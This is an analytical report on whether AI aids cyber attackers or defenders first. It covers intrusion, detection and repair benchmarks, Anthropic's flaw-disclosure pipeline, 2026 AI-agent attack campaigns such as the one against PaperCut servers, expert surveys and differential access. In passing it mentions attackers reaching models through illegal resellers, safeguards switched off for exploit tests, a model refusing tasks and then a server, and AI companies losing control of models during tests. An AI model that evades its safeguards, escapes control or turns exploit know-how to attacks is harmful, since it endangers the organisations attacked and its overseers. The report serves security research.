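The available repair scores can't fill this gap. Compagna (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 vulnerability-fixing tasks. The model produced working code in 59.8% of them but a secure solution in only 19.0%. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, which wrote working exploits in 88.4% of the Firefox attempts. These scores may exaggerate attack's lead over repair, because the Firefox test had fewer protections than a real browser and let the model choose the easiest crash.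 The repair tasks also involved different flaws, and Fable 5 ran out of time unusually often. Its safeguards, which Anthropic turns off when it measures exploit writing, may also have lowered the repair score.

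## Experiments on intrusion, detection and response

A patch closes a flaw but doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it, so much of a defender's work begins after a break-in. Computers keep logs of events such as logins, program starts and network connections, and large organisations employ analysts to monitor these logs. Security software raises an alert when it detects suspicious activity. Analysts investigate the alerts, and some also search the logs for intruders who set off no alert, which is called threat hunting. When analysts find an intruder, they have to work out how the intruder got in, what was reached, and what was left behind to allow a return. They then have to clean up, if possible without stopping the service, since a hospital, for example, can't easily do without its patient records for a day.

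Matched pairs are harder to build from these tasks than from exploits and patches. The natural counterpart of detecting an intruder is avoiding detection, but the available experiments either compare defence with breaking in or test defence alone.

### The same models as attackers and investigators

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave the same models one test of attack and one of defence. The attack test was Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from hacking competitions. In each challenge, the agent must break into a system or solve a puzzle to find and submit a hidden piece of text called a flag. The defence test was an exercise from Splunk, which makes software for searching logs. The agent searches a fictional company's logs to answer 31 questions about two incidents, a defaced website and a ransomware infection. After a wrong answer, the agent receives a hint,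 which reduces the points it can still earn.

The table shows some of the results. Agents could usually spend up to $2.10 on each challenge or question.

| Model | Attack: Cybench challenges solved | Defence: Splunk points earned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% | 73.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first run | 9.4% | 91.4% |
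| GPT-5.6 Sol, later run | 87.2% | 78.8% |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher on defence than on attack, and GPT-5.5 did the reverse. Each percentage depends on how hard the test is, so the 18-point gap between Opus 4.8's scores doesn't show that it is better at defence. Opus 4.8 solved an average of 29.7 of the 39 attack challenges in Cybench. If Cybench had left out nine challenges that Opus 4.8 failed, the model would have scored 99% and seemed better at attack.

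Comparing models within each test avoids this problem. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 at attack but lost to it at defence, which suggests that the scores depend partly on different skills and not only on general capability. Even this comparison is uncertain, because scores varied a lot between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on attack in the first run because it refused most of the tasks, and its score rose after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. But its defence score fell by almost 13 points, although it had refused none of the defensive questions in the first run. Two other GPT-5.6 models lost similar amounts, and Kassianik and colleagues could not isolate the cause. These drops are about as large as Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 on defence.

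Some models could also answer many of the questions from memory. The Splunk exercise has been public for years, so the researchers repeated the questions without giving the models any logs or tools. Opus 4.8 still earned 50.0% of the points, and 74.8% when it was also given the answers to earlier, related questions, as the agents in the main test were. Claude Fable 5 earned only 19.9% under the same conditions.

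A rough correction counts only the points that a model could not earn without the logs. Opus 4.8 missed 25.2% of the points without the logs and gained 19.1 percentage points with them, or about 76% of what it had missed. By the same calculation, Fable 5 gained about 86% and GPT-5.5 about 50%. Fable 5 therefore ranks above Opus 4.8, although its full score was lower (88.4%). This correction is probably too harsh on models that remember a lot, since the questions they can't answer from memory may be the hardest. Memory may also have raised the Cybench scores, because those challenges are public too.

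### What a larger budget buys

A larger budget helped DeepSeek V4 Flash a lot on attack but hardly at all on defence. It solved 86.4% of the Cybench challenges when it could spend up to $2.10. When Kassianik and colleagues recounted the runs that had cost more than $0.80 as failures, its score fell to 76.1%. They reran the Splunk questions with the limit doubled from $2.10 to $4.20, and its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. They conclude that investigation depends more on choosing the right searches than on the amount of effort. This would fit the earlier argument about retrying, since an investigator with a wrong answer may not know it is wrong.

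However, doubling the limit barely tested the effect of extra spending. The second run cost about $39 in total and the first about $44, so the spending limit can't have been the main constraint on the agent. When the researchers applied the $0.80 limit to the first run, the agent lost no points. A separate limit of 250 messages cut off 14 of the 93 attempts in the second run, which may have lowered the score.

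Other models don't all show the same pattern. Raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 added 18.8 points to Opus 4.8's attack score and 2.6 to its defence score, whereas GPT-5.5 gained 2.6 points on attack and 6.9 on defence. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve on attack because it had already solved most of the challenges for less than $0.80 each.

### Searching logs without a lead

In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) tested whether an AI agent could find attacks without being asked questions that reveal there was one, such as what address it came from. They built 26 simulated attack campaigns from recordings of real attack procedures and mixed each one into a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. The agent had to search the database and submit the exact time of every malicious event.

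The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events in each of 13 tactics, which are standard categories of attacker behaviour such as stealing passwords. Opus 4.6 reached that level in 5 tactics, and the other four models reached it in none.

The 3.8% figure understates the model's performance. In a larger run with 11 models, Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the events, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. Yet Williams (2026), in *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*, reports that it detected an average of 46% of the evidence for each tactic. Both figures can be right if some tactics produce far more events than others. For example, if one tactic produces 1,000 events and another produces 10, an agent that finds 10 of the first kind and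 9 of the second has found 1.9% of all events but an average of 45.5% per tactic. A defender who wants to know what an intruder did may care more about the average per tactic, because finding one event in a burst of a thousand can reveal the burst. Still, every model missed some categories of attack completely.

Agents in the larger run could make up to 50 database queries, but some models stopped early because they judged the task complete. Black Hat MEA points out that defenders get no signal when a search is complete. Repair agents faced the same problem on PatchBench.

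The benchmark comes from Simbian, which sells AI tools for security teams. Its chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, is one of the benchmark's three authors. Kumar told Williams that Simbian achieves 95% accuracy for its customers by surrounding the model with a "harness", software that guides it with outside information. Simbian therefore benefits from a finding that models do badly on their own. Because the 95% figure is for customers' systems rather than the benchmark, it doesn't show how much the harness would raise the 3.8%.

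Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 report much better, though conflicting, results. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents unverified leads about 56 reconstructed attacks by skilled, persistent intruders. On average, 11 models retrieved enough evidence to establish 44.3% of the attackers' actions that the logs could show. The evidence cited in their reports supported only 25.0%, because the agents failed to properly cite some of what they had retrieved.

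In *LEGION* (2026), a November benchmark on finding weak signals among misleading ones, the leading agents identified between 89% and 97% of attack events. Their scores were 11 to 15 points lower on campaigns that lasted several days than on shorter cases that required combining several sources. Between 28% and 39% of the technical clues they reported, such as addresses supposedly used by the attacker, were wrong, so a defender who acted on all of them might block legitimate traffic. Because LEGION and the April benchmark use different data, comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference in results comes from better models, but LEGION's results make the April result a poor guide to what agents can do now.

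### Cleaning up after a break-in

In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the later stages of a defender's work. They attacked ten of their own cloud servers and copied the disks. Each agent received a copy along with alerts and scan results from a security product. The alerts covered only 30 to 40% of the attacker's actions, so the agent had to find the rest on the disk. It then had to explain what had happened and write a plan for removing the intruder and fixing the weaknesses.

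The researchers divided the work into 280 checkpoints. Three AI judges scored each agent on whether it had detected each problem and whether its plan would fix it. A human expert graded a sample without seeing the judges' scores, and the expert's scores were within one point of theirs for 98% of the checkpoints.

All 23 models scored higher on detection than on planning. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best results, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, not counting one server on which it refused to work. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% for detection and 36.0% for planning. The agents often took the right first step, such as stopping a malicious program, but then did not replace stolen passwords or check that the server's normal services still worked. No model found and fixed everything on any server.

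Agents were also better at finding malicious files, programs and addresses (75.4% on average) than persistence mechanisms (58.8%), which let an intruder return after a restart or clean-up. One example is a scheduled task that reinstalls the malicious program every night. Many persistence mechanisms set off no alert, and the counting argument applies to them because missing one may be enough to let the intruder back in. If an agent had an independent 58.8% chance of finding each mechanism, it would find all five on a server only about 7% of the time. The agents still did far better than the conventional scanner that Wang, Chen and colleagues ran on the same disks, which scored 2.1% on persistence.

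Many of these failures seem to come from poor procedure rather than a lack of skill. Some of the agents received a written version of the general routine that experienced responders follow, with no information about the ten servers. With it, Opus 4.7's detection score for persistence rose from 68% to 88%, and its planning score from 49% to 75%. On one server, GPT-5.4's planning score rose from 26% to 83%. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on another server, probably because the model stopped when it reached the end of the routine.

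### Keeping a service running under attack

The SecRespond agents wrote plans but didn't carry them out, so their scores don't show whether a server would have kept working after the repair. The 2025 contest study, *Cybersecurity AI*, measured this directly. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent that defended its own machine and another that attacked the opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced. A match lasted 15 minutes, during which the contest platform repeatedly checked whether each machine's services were working.

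| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Attacker also captured a flag | 6 | 13.0% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender also kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender also kept every intruder out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders patched a flaw much more often than attackers got in, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). When a successful defence also had to keep services running, attackers were slightly ahead, by 28.3% to 23.9%, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.81). Some defending agents lost points for availability because they changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

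This result doesn't show that attack and defence were equally easy, because with only 46 teams the 95% confidence interval runs from a 14-point lead for defence to a 22-point lead for attack. It also depends on what counts as a successful attack. If an attacker has to capture a flag as well as get in, attack succeeds 13.0% of the time, which is below the success rate for defence under even the strictest standard.

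The rules gave each side some advantages. Defenders started with full control of their machines, while attackers knew only an address. Fifteen minutes was often too short for an attack with several steps, whereas a real intruder might have weeks. But defenders also had to find and fix flaws quickly, which may explain some of the broken services. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the results don't describe fully autonomous attack or defence.

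### Guided questions and open search

Defensive scores vary enormously with how much the agent knows at the start.

| Test | What the agent starts with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Splunk exercise | A specific question, often with earlier answers | 93.9% of points (Opus 4.8) |
| *SecRespond* | Alerts for 30–40% of the attacker's actions | 78.2% for detection (Opus 4.6) |
| *APTInvestBench* | Unverified leads | Evidence for 44.3% of actions (average of 11 models) |
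| *Cyber Defense Benchmark* | Logs with no hints | 3.8% of malicious events (Opus 4.6) |

Opus 4.6 was tested on both benchmarks, so differences between models can't explain the gap between 78.2% on SecRespond and 3.8% on the Cyber Defense Benchmark. But SecRespond agents examined a disk and got credit for identifying a problem, whereas agents on the Cyber Defense Benchmark had to list every event the problem had produced. The latter's average of 46% per tactic is closer to what SecRespond measures, and using it narrows the gap to about 32 percentage points.

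*Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison, in which the same models analysed written reports of attacks using either ordinary open-ended instructions or a fixed workflow that broke the analysis into steps. On five tasks that involved choosing a response, the workflow raised GPT-5.1's score by roughly 2 to 11 points over the best open-ended instructions. It helped more with reconstructing the order of events, where accuracy rose by over 20%, and less with self-contained tasks such as recognising that an intruder had gained extra privileges. Some of the gain may come from the workflow's tools, which included a search for current security advice.

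In that experiment, the guidance was about how to work, and the model already had the relevant report. Knowing where to look may matter more. In the Splunk exercise, giving Opus 4.8 the answers to earlier questions raised its score by almost 25 points, even when it had no logs to search. No published experiment appears to have given the same agents the same logs with and without a lead, so the size of this effect in a real search is unknown.

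Agents are already good at answering specific questions about an intrusion and following up alerts. They have had more difficulty with hidden persistence mechanisms, complete clean-up, and repairs that keep a service running. In April 2026 they were very weak at open search, but LEGION suggests that the best agents have since become much better at it. Only the contest study compares any of these tasks with attack on the same machines, and it is too small and too old to show whether attack or defence capabilities emerge first.

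## Records of software repair and of attacks

Tests of models can't show whether offensive or defensive uses of AI will be deployed first, because a patch protects nobody until people have checked, released and installed it. Records from 2026 are a better guide. Defenders used AI to find a huge number of flaws, most of which are still unpatched. The best-documented attackers used AI mainly on flaws for which a patch already existed.

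### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

One of Anthropic's Claude models found a critical flaw in Ghost, a program for publishing blogs and newsletters. The flaw let someone read a site's database without logging in. A finding like this starts as a candidate, Anthropic's term for any crash or suspected flaw that a model reports. Nobody yet knows whether a candidate is real, how serious it is, or whether someone else has already reported it.

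According to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), the company then sends many candidates to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is, and writes a report for the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code. Anthropic sends other findings to the maintainers without this check, sometimes at their request.

When someone reports a security flaw in a program, the maintainers have to understand the report, decide whether the flaw matters, write a patch, make sure it breaks nothing else and release a new version. Everyone who runs the program on their own server then has to install that version. Until they do, their sites stay open to attack, and the release may have shown attackers where the flaw is.

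The table lists who must act at each step and how many findings had got that far by 2 November 2026.

| Step | Who must act | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Find a possible flaw | Anthropic, using Claude | 37,966 candidates |
| Check that it is real | Outside security firms | 6,376 reviewed, 6,009 confirmed |
| Report it | Security firms or Anthropic | 1,862 after review, 3,225 directly |
| Respond to the report | Maintainers | 3,635 acknowledged |
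| Write and release a patch | Maintainers | 629 patched |
| Install the patch | Everyone who runs the software | Not counted |

At least 28,000 candidate flaws, about three-quarters of the total, had not reached a security firm or a maintainer. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report. Even some confirmed flaws were still unreported.

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the rest. Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity flaws, so the findings still in the queue could be less reliable. The confirmed findings also include flaws that someone had already reported and real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because outsiders can't normally reach the affected code.

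### Why so few flaws have a patch

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, or 6%. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, preserves these early figures. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, or 12%.

Both percentages understate how many of these flaws maintainers will eventually patch, because many of the reports were recent. Suppose that Anthropic reported 1,000 flaws on the first day of each month from January, and that maintainers patched each batch four months later. By 2 May, maintainers would have patched 1,000 of the 5,000 reported flaws, or 20%, even though they would eventually patch all of them.

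Following one batch of reports over time would be fairer, but the published totals allow only a rough range. If all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers had patched 39% of those flaws by November. If every patch after 22 May was for a newer report, the share had stayed at 6%.

The patched share will never reach 100%. Nobody independently checked the 3,225 findings that Anthropic reported directly, so some are probably false alarms, and maintainers will decide that others aren't worth fixing. Anthropic may also be unaware of some patches.

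In the example with monthly batches, the number of unpatched flaws would level off at 4,000. Anthropic's actual backlog nearly tripled between May and November, from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month, and maintainers patched about 100. For the backlog to level off, maintainers would have to release several times as many patches each month, or Anthropic would have to report far fewer flaws. In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that maintainers are receiving more security reports than before and says it considers their existing load when deciding whom to contact.

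### Doubts about the figures

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He wrote this in June, when many of the reports were only weeks old, which probably partly explains why so few flaws had patches.

Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. It instead publishes a hash of each finding, a short code calculated from the full description. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text has not changed. But outsiders can't judge whether a flaw is real or serious until they see the details.

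About five months after the project began, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a discrepancy between two of Anthropic's own totals. The dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched, but the detailed ledger of findings marked only 202 as fixed. If the lower number was right, maintainers had patched about half as many flaws as the dashboard showed. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but both totals were public, so anyone could compare them.

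Garrity also doubted Anthropic's rate of valid findings, then 91.4%, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence, because a withdrawn entry may still describe a real flaw. Anthropic withdraws an entry if someone edits its description, since the edit changes the hash. But in November, Anthropic did lower three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates. A maintainer who receives three reports of one flaw has to read all three to learn that they describe the same flaw.

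Maintainers also judged the flaws less serious than Claude did. Among findings that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% critical or high severity, and maintainers 51.3%. The gap may exaggerate Claude's usual error, because Anthropic prioritises findings that look serious, and those will include many that Claude has overrated. Still, if nearly every report looks urgent, the ratings don't help maintainers choose which flaw to fix first.

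Delays in reporting also matter, because attackers could find a flaw while it is waiting to be reported. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Presumably someone else had found these flaws, or a maintainer had removed them while changing the code for another reason.

### Mozilla's 271 fixes

Mozilla worked much faster. After the Mythos Preview search of Firefox described earlier, it shipped 271 fixes in a single release, more than 40% of the number of patches Anthropic had counted across 680 projects by November.

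The number of reports can't by itself explain why other projects were slower. Anthropic's 5,087 reports average about seven per project, far fewer than Mozilla handled. However, some projects will have received many more than seven, and most also get reports from other people.

Mozilla's main advantage was probably its control over nearly every step in the table. It employs engineers who know the code and can check a finding, write the patch and put it in the next release. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users only have to restart the browser. Mozilla had also recently dealt with the flaws that Opus 4.6 found, so its staff had some practice with AI-generated reports. A small project may depend on a few volunteers who fit the same work around their jobs and can't make anyone install the patch.

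Claude models found the flaws in both cases, so differences in AI skill are unlikely to explain most of the gap. The comparison is still rough, because Firefox's flaws may have been easier to fix. A count of shipped fixes also doesn't show how many would pass a test as strict as PatchBench's.

### Attacks in 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attacks by AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in such attacks since September. Attackers were taking agents that security professionals had built for authorised testing and running them on cheap open models or on models accessed through illegal resellers.

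According to the NCSC, the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little, but exploited no new kinds of weakness. They were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that later versions might be stealthier. It said that standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The rise is therefore good evidence that attackers adopted AI quickly, but poor evidence that defenders could not have stopped them.

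Google reported a more automated kind of attack on 16 November, in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Its researchers had found a system that used several AI models to turn newly released patches for web applications into exploits, and then ran those exploits with no person involved. Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks of this kind as of its previous report two months earlier (Riley, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, 2026). The server hosting the system also held data stolen from victims, so the system was more than an experiment.

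Google suggests that attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on patched flaws than to search for zero-days. A patch shows where the flaw was, so an attacker who starts from the patch needs less skill than the defender who found and fixed the flaw. A model that can exploit a patched flaw might therefore be unable to find the same flaw unaided.

### The campaign against PaperCut servers

PaperCut makes software that schools and companies use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 it issued emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026). Riley reports that security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day.

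GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, traced a much larger campaign that began four days after the patches came out (GreyNoise, 2026). On 31 August, an attacker working with AI went from an empty workspace to breaking into a first victim's server in just under four hours. The next day, hundreds of AI agents launched the full campaign and broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the end of 2 September, the attacker had compromised at least 440 servers at 395 organisations that GreyNoise could identify. Nearly half of the servers belonged to the education sector.

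The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the attacker didn't need a restricted model such as Mythos Preview. The agents also didn't have to be very reliable. The attacker had told them to avoid 28 countries, but according to GreyNoise's figures, 20 of the 440 servers were in those countries. An attacker can tolerate that error rate, but a maintainer whose patches broke one server in 22 would soon have to withdraw them.

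Many of the break-ins went no further than the print server. GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full control of the network at only 12 organisations. The attacker had not yet followed up on many of the break-ins, so the other 97% of victims had not necessarily defended their networks successfully. Ordinary precautions helped. A commercial filter that blocks suspicious web traffic stopped the attack on at least one target, while some victims lost control of their networks because they had never installed patches for flaws dating from 2021.

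A better AI system for writing patches would not have helped these organisations after 27 August, because PaperCut had already written the patches. Earlier, an AI search of PaperCut's code might have found the flaws before any attacker did. The campaign shows that attackers can use AI effectively before many defenders have installed an existing fix, but it is not evidence that AI could exploit these flaws before it could repair them.

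### How attacks come to light

Much of the best evidence about these attacks exists because the attackers were careless. Google found the automated exploit system on a server that its operator had left exposed. *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, by the security firm Blackpoint Cyber, traces the PaperCut attacks to similarly exposed files. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes another campaign, reported in July, that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks could study in unusual detail because the attacker's AI agent had exposed its own files.

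More careful attackers probably leave less evidence, so public reports may miss the most skilled uses of AI. The reports could also overstate AI's share of attacks if AI agents are noisier than human intruders, as the NCSC says, because investigators would then notice a larger share of the agents' attacks.

Investigators usually have to infer that an attacker used AI. In May 2026, Google announced the first zero-day exploit it believed someone had developed with AI. The Next Web reports that the clues included a made-up severity score and code laid out like a textbook example. An attacker could remove such clues in minutes, and a person who learned from textbooks might write in the same style. The evidence of AI use is much stronger in the PaperCut case, where Blackpoint recovered dated files that resemble an agent's working notes, including completed tasks, obstacles and ideas to try next.

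Records of attacks and repairs are also hard to compare, because Anthropic publishes running totals of its reports while criminals have good reason to hide their successes. The counts of 629 patches and 440 compromised servers therefore can't show which side is ahead.

### Time to exploit and time to install

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) shows that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August (reported by Greig, 2026, in *Google*). Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average of exploited vulnerabilities therefore rose by about two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6.

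As far as anyone knows, attackers still exploited very few of the disclosed flaws. If disclosures rose steadily from January to August, there were about 63,000, or roughly 450 for every one that Google knew attackers had exploited. Google attributes the increase in exploitation to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. For most organisations, quickly patching the few flaws that attackers are likely to exploit may matter more than keeping up with every patch.

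Over seven years, the average time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 63 days to below zero, meaning that exploitation came before disclosure on average. The figures are from a report by Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google, as cited by the security company Zafran. Most of those seven years came before AI models could write serious exploits, so AI can't have caused the whole decline.

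A negative average time from disclosure to exploitation means that exploitation typically came before disclosure, but some defenders may still have had time to act. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its disclosure and another 10 days after, the average is minus 10 days, even though the owner of a system with the second flaw had 10 days to act. An increase in zero-day attacks could also lower the average even if attackers took just as long as before to exploit disclosed flaws.

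Good figures on installation are harder to find. In the British survey mentioned earlier, most businesses had no policy of updating within two weeks, and those that had one may not have followed it. Two weeks would have been too slow for PaperCut, since the mass campaign began four days after the patches came out. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

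Organisations were slow to install patches long before AI could carry out attacks. Some PaperCut victims had gone years without installing fixes for flaws from 2021. The NCSC said in an earlier forecast that system owners already had to hurry to apply fixes before attackers used the flaws, and that AI would increase attacks on those who were too slow. Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, has since told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. The Record reports that the agency traces the problem to decades of technical debt, the backlog of work left by shortcuts and postponed maintenance.

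### Slow models or slow organisations

A delay is evidence about AI skill only if a more capable model would shorten it. Better models would do little to shorten installation delays directly, though they might help indirectly by making patches reliable enough for more organisations to install them automatically.

The cause of delays in writing and releasing patches is harder to identify. Maintainers may have too little time, but they need that time partly because AI-written patches, as the PatchBench results suggest, are too unreliable to release without close reading. An apparent shortage of volunteers may therefore partly reflect AI's limited skill at writing patches.

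Anthropic could separate the two causes by attaching a proposed patch and a thorough set of tests to a random half of its reports. If those reports led to fixes much sooner, the work of writing and testing patches would be a main cause of the delay, and better models could reduce it. If the fixes took just as long, the delay would more likely come from the time maintainers need to read reports, review changes and prepare releases.

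Whether organisations use AI for defence before attackers use it against them already varies. Mozilla used AI to find and fix flaws in Firefox early in 2026, months before the PaperCut campaign. Many of the schools in that campaign were probably attacked with AI before they had used it for defence, even though their supplier had given them a working patch four days earlier.

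## Expert assessments and giving defenders access first

In recent surveys, most experts expected AI to help attackers more than defenders over the next few years, though many thought defenders would catch up later. A common policy response is to let defenders use a powerful model before attackers can get anything comparable. How well this works depends on how long the head start lasts and what defenders can do in that time.

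### Why attackers may gain first

The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert review for policymakers, bases its forecast on how easily each side can shorten its work. AI lets attackers find a flaw, write an exploit and deceive an employee in fewer steps. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything, and this work is harder to shorten.

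Suppose an attack takes ten days, nine of analysis and one of waiting. A repair also takes ten days, but only four are analysis, and the other six are spent on approvals, testing and waiting until the system can be shut down. If AI makes analysis ten times faster for both sides, the attack takes 1.9 days and the repair 6.4. Attackers would then benefit from deployed models before defenders did, even if the models were equally good at attack and repair.

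The National Academies think AI could favour defenders over a longer period, since defenders can see the inside of their own systems. Defenders could search for flaws, patch them and watch for intruders continuously instead of in occasional checks. That would require sustained investment and better coordination. The National Academies also say there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI performs offensive or defensive tasks. Their forecast is therefore a judgement rather than a projection from data, and they present it without formal findings or recommendations.

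### What surveyed experts expect

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked security and AI specialists whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from frontier AI. The scale ran from 0 (only attackers benefit) to 100 (only defenders benefit), with 50 meaning parity. The average was 34.2 for the next two years, 43.6 for five years and 49.8 for ten.

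The sample was small and not random. The researchers emailed colleagues and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 129 people who opened it, 34 finished, and no question had more than 46 answers. Even with 46 answers from a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 27 to 42 for the two-year score and from about 37 to 50 for the five-year score.

The experts disagreed about which side would have the advantage at ten years. Their average answer was near 50, which represents parity, but the standard deviation was 26 points, so many must have expected a clear advantage for one side or the other. Even for the next two years, about 29% expected defenders to benefit more.

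The survey also asked when AI would be able to perform particular tasks without help, which bears more directly on which capabilities will come first. In the table, 1 means AI can already do the task, 2 means it will be able to within two years, and 3 means in three to five years.

| Task | Attack | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving people with fraudulent messages, or blocking the messages | 1.4 | 1.7 |
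| Committing fraud through business email, or preventing it | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Imitating biometric patterns such as a person's typing, or blocking logins that use the imitation | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Average of all tasks involving computer systems | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Average of all tasks involving deception of people | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The experts expected attack to come first in all three closest matches, though two of the gaps were smaller than the gaps between the averages. Some defensive tasks also had a demanding standard. The one they expected to take longest was finding the root cause of every vulnerability, whereas an attacker doesn't have to exploit them all.

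When Potter and colleagues asked for reasons, respondents most often gave the counting argument. They also said that defenders can tolerate fewer errors. The survey shows that many specialists find these arguments convincing, but it isn't independent evidence that the arguments are right.

A newer survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), included 42 cybersecurity experts. In the near term, 57% expected the balance to shift towards attackers, yet 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains for defence. Both expectations can be right if attackers gain even more. The survey closed before several incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI companies lost control of models during security tests, and its lead author thinks those would have changed some answers. Among 25 experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, 52% thought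 AI helped offence more in chemical and biological weapons, and 12% thought defence had the advantage.

### Disagreements about facts and about timing

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that AI had, on balance, helped defenders up to that point by letting them do more work and respond to attacks in real time. Potter and colleagues, however, reviewed 183 publications from 2021 to August 2025 and found that AI had influenced attack much more than defence, with no evidence that it had affected the installation of fixes.

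This disagreement probably arises partly because the two accounts differ in what they count as AI. Potter and colleagues studied large general-purpose models and the agents built on them, whereas CNAS also considered older automated tools. Defenders have long used machine learning to recognise malicious programs and unusual network traffic, as Potter and colleagues acknowledge. A difference in time horizon can't explain the disagreement, since both accounts cover the period up to late summer 2025.

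The forecasts also differ. CNAS warns that AI could come to favour attackers, while the National Academies think it could eventually favour defenders. CNAS gives no dates, so both could be right if its warning applies to the next few years and the National Academies' forecast applies to the years after that.

They disagree more directly about cost. CNAS argues that the best models may need so much computing power that defenders can't afford to run them on everything they own, while attackers can afford to run them on a few targets. Suppose a company has 1,000 programs and searching each one costs $2,000. Searching them all costs the company $2 million, while an attacker who searches five spends $10,000. If the price falls by 90%, the company still spends 200 times as much as the attacker, but its bill falls to $200,000, which many large companies could afford. Defenders can also share costs,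 because one search of a widely used library can protect everyone who uses it. CNAS's worry is therefore strongest if the best models keep getting more expensive to run, and for software that only one organisation uses.

Other assessments do not conclude that AI favors either side. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from over 100 experts, describes growing evidence of AI use in real attacks but leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Lohn examined nine common arguments for an offensive advantage, nine for a defensive one and 48 claims about the nature of cyber conflict, and from these listed 44 ways AI might change cyber conflict, some good for attackers and others for defenders. Lohn considers the evaluations preliminary and thinks the subject has too many parts for one overall answer. The effects could well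 be opposite for a criminal attacking a school and a spy agency attacking a ministry.

### Letting defenders go first

Policy researchers have proposed "differential access", in which developers favour defenders when deciding who can use a model's cyber capabilities. The developer first assesses how dangerous the model would be if misused, then considers how safely each defender could use it and how many other people depend on that defender's work.

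The proposal has three levels of access. For low-risk capabilities, the developer encourages everyone to use the model, perhaps with subsidies for important defenders. For riskier ones, it checks users' identities, monitors their activity and limits what each can do. For the most dangerous, it gives access to only a few users. A government or company could also run such a model for other organisations and give them only the results, so that a water utility could learn about its weaknesses without having a tool for attacking other utilities.

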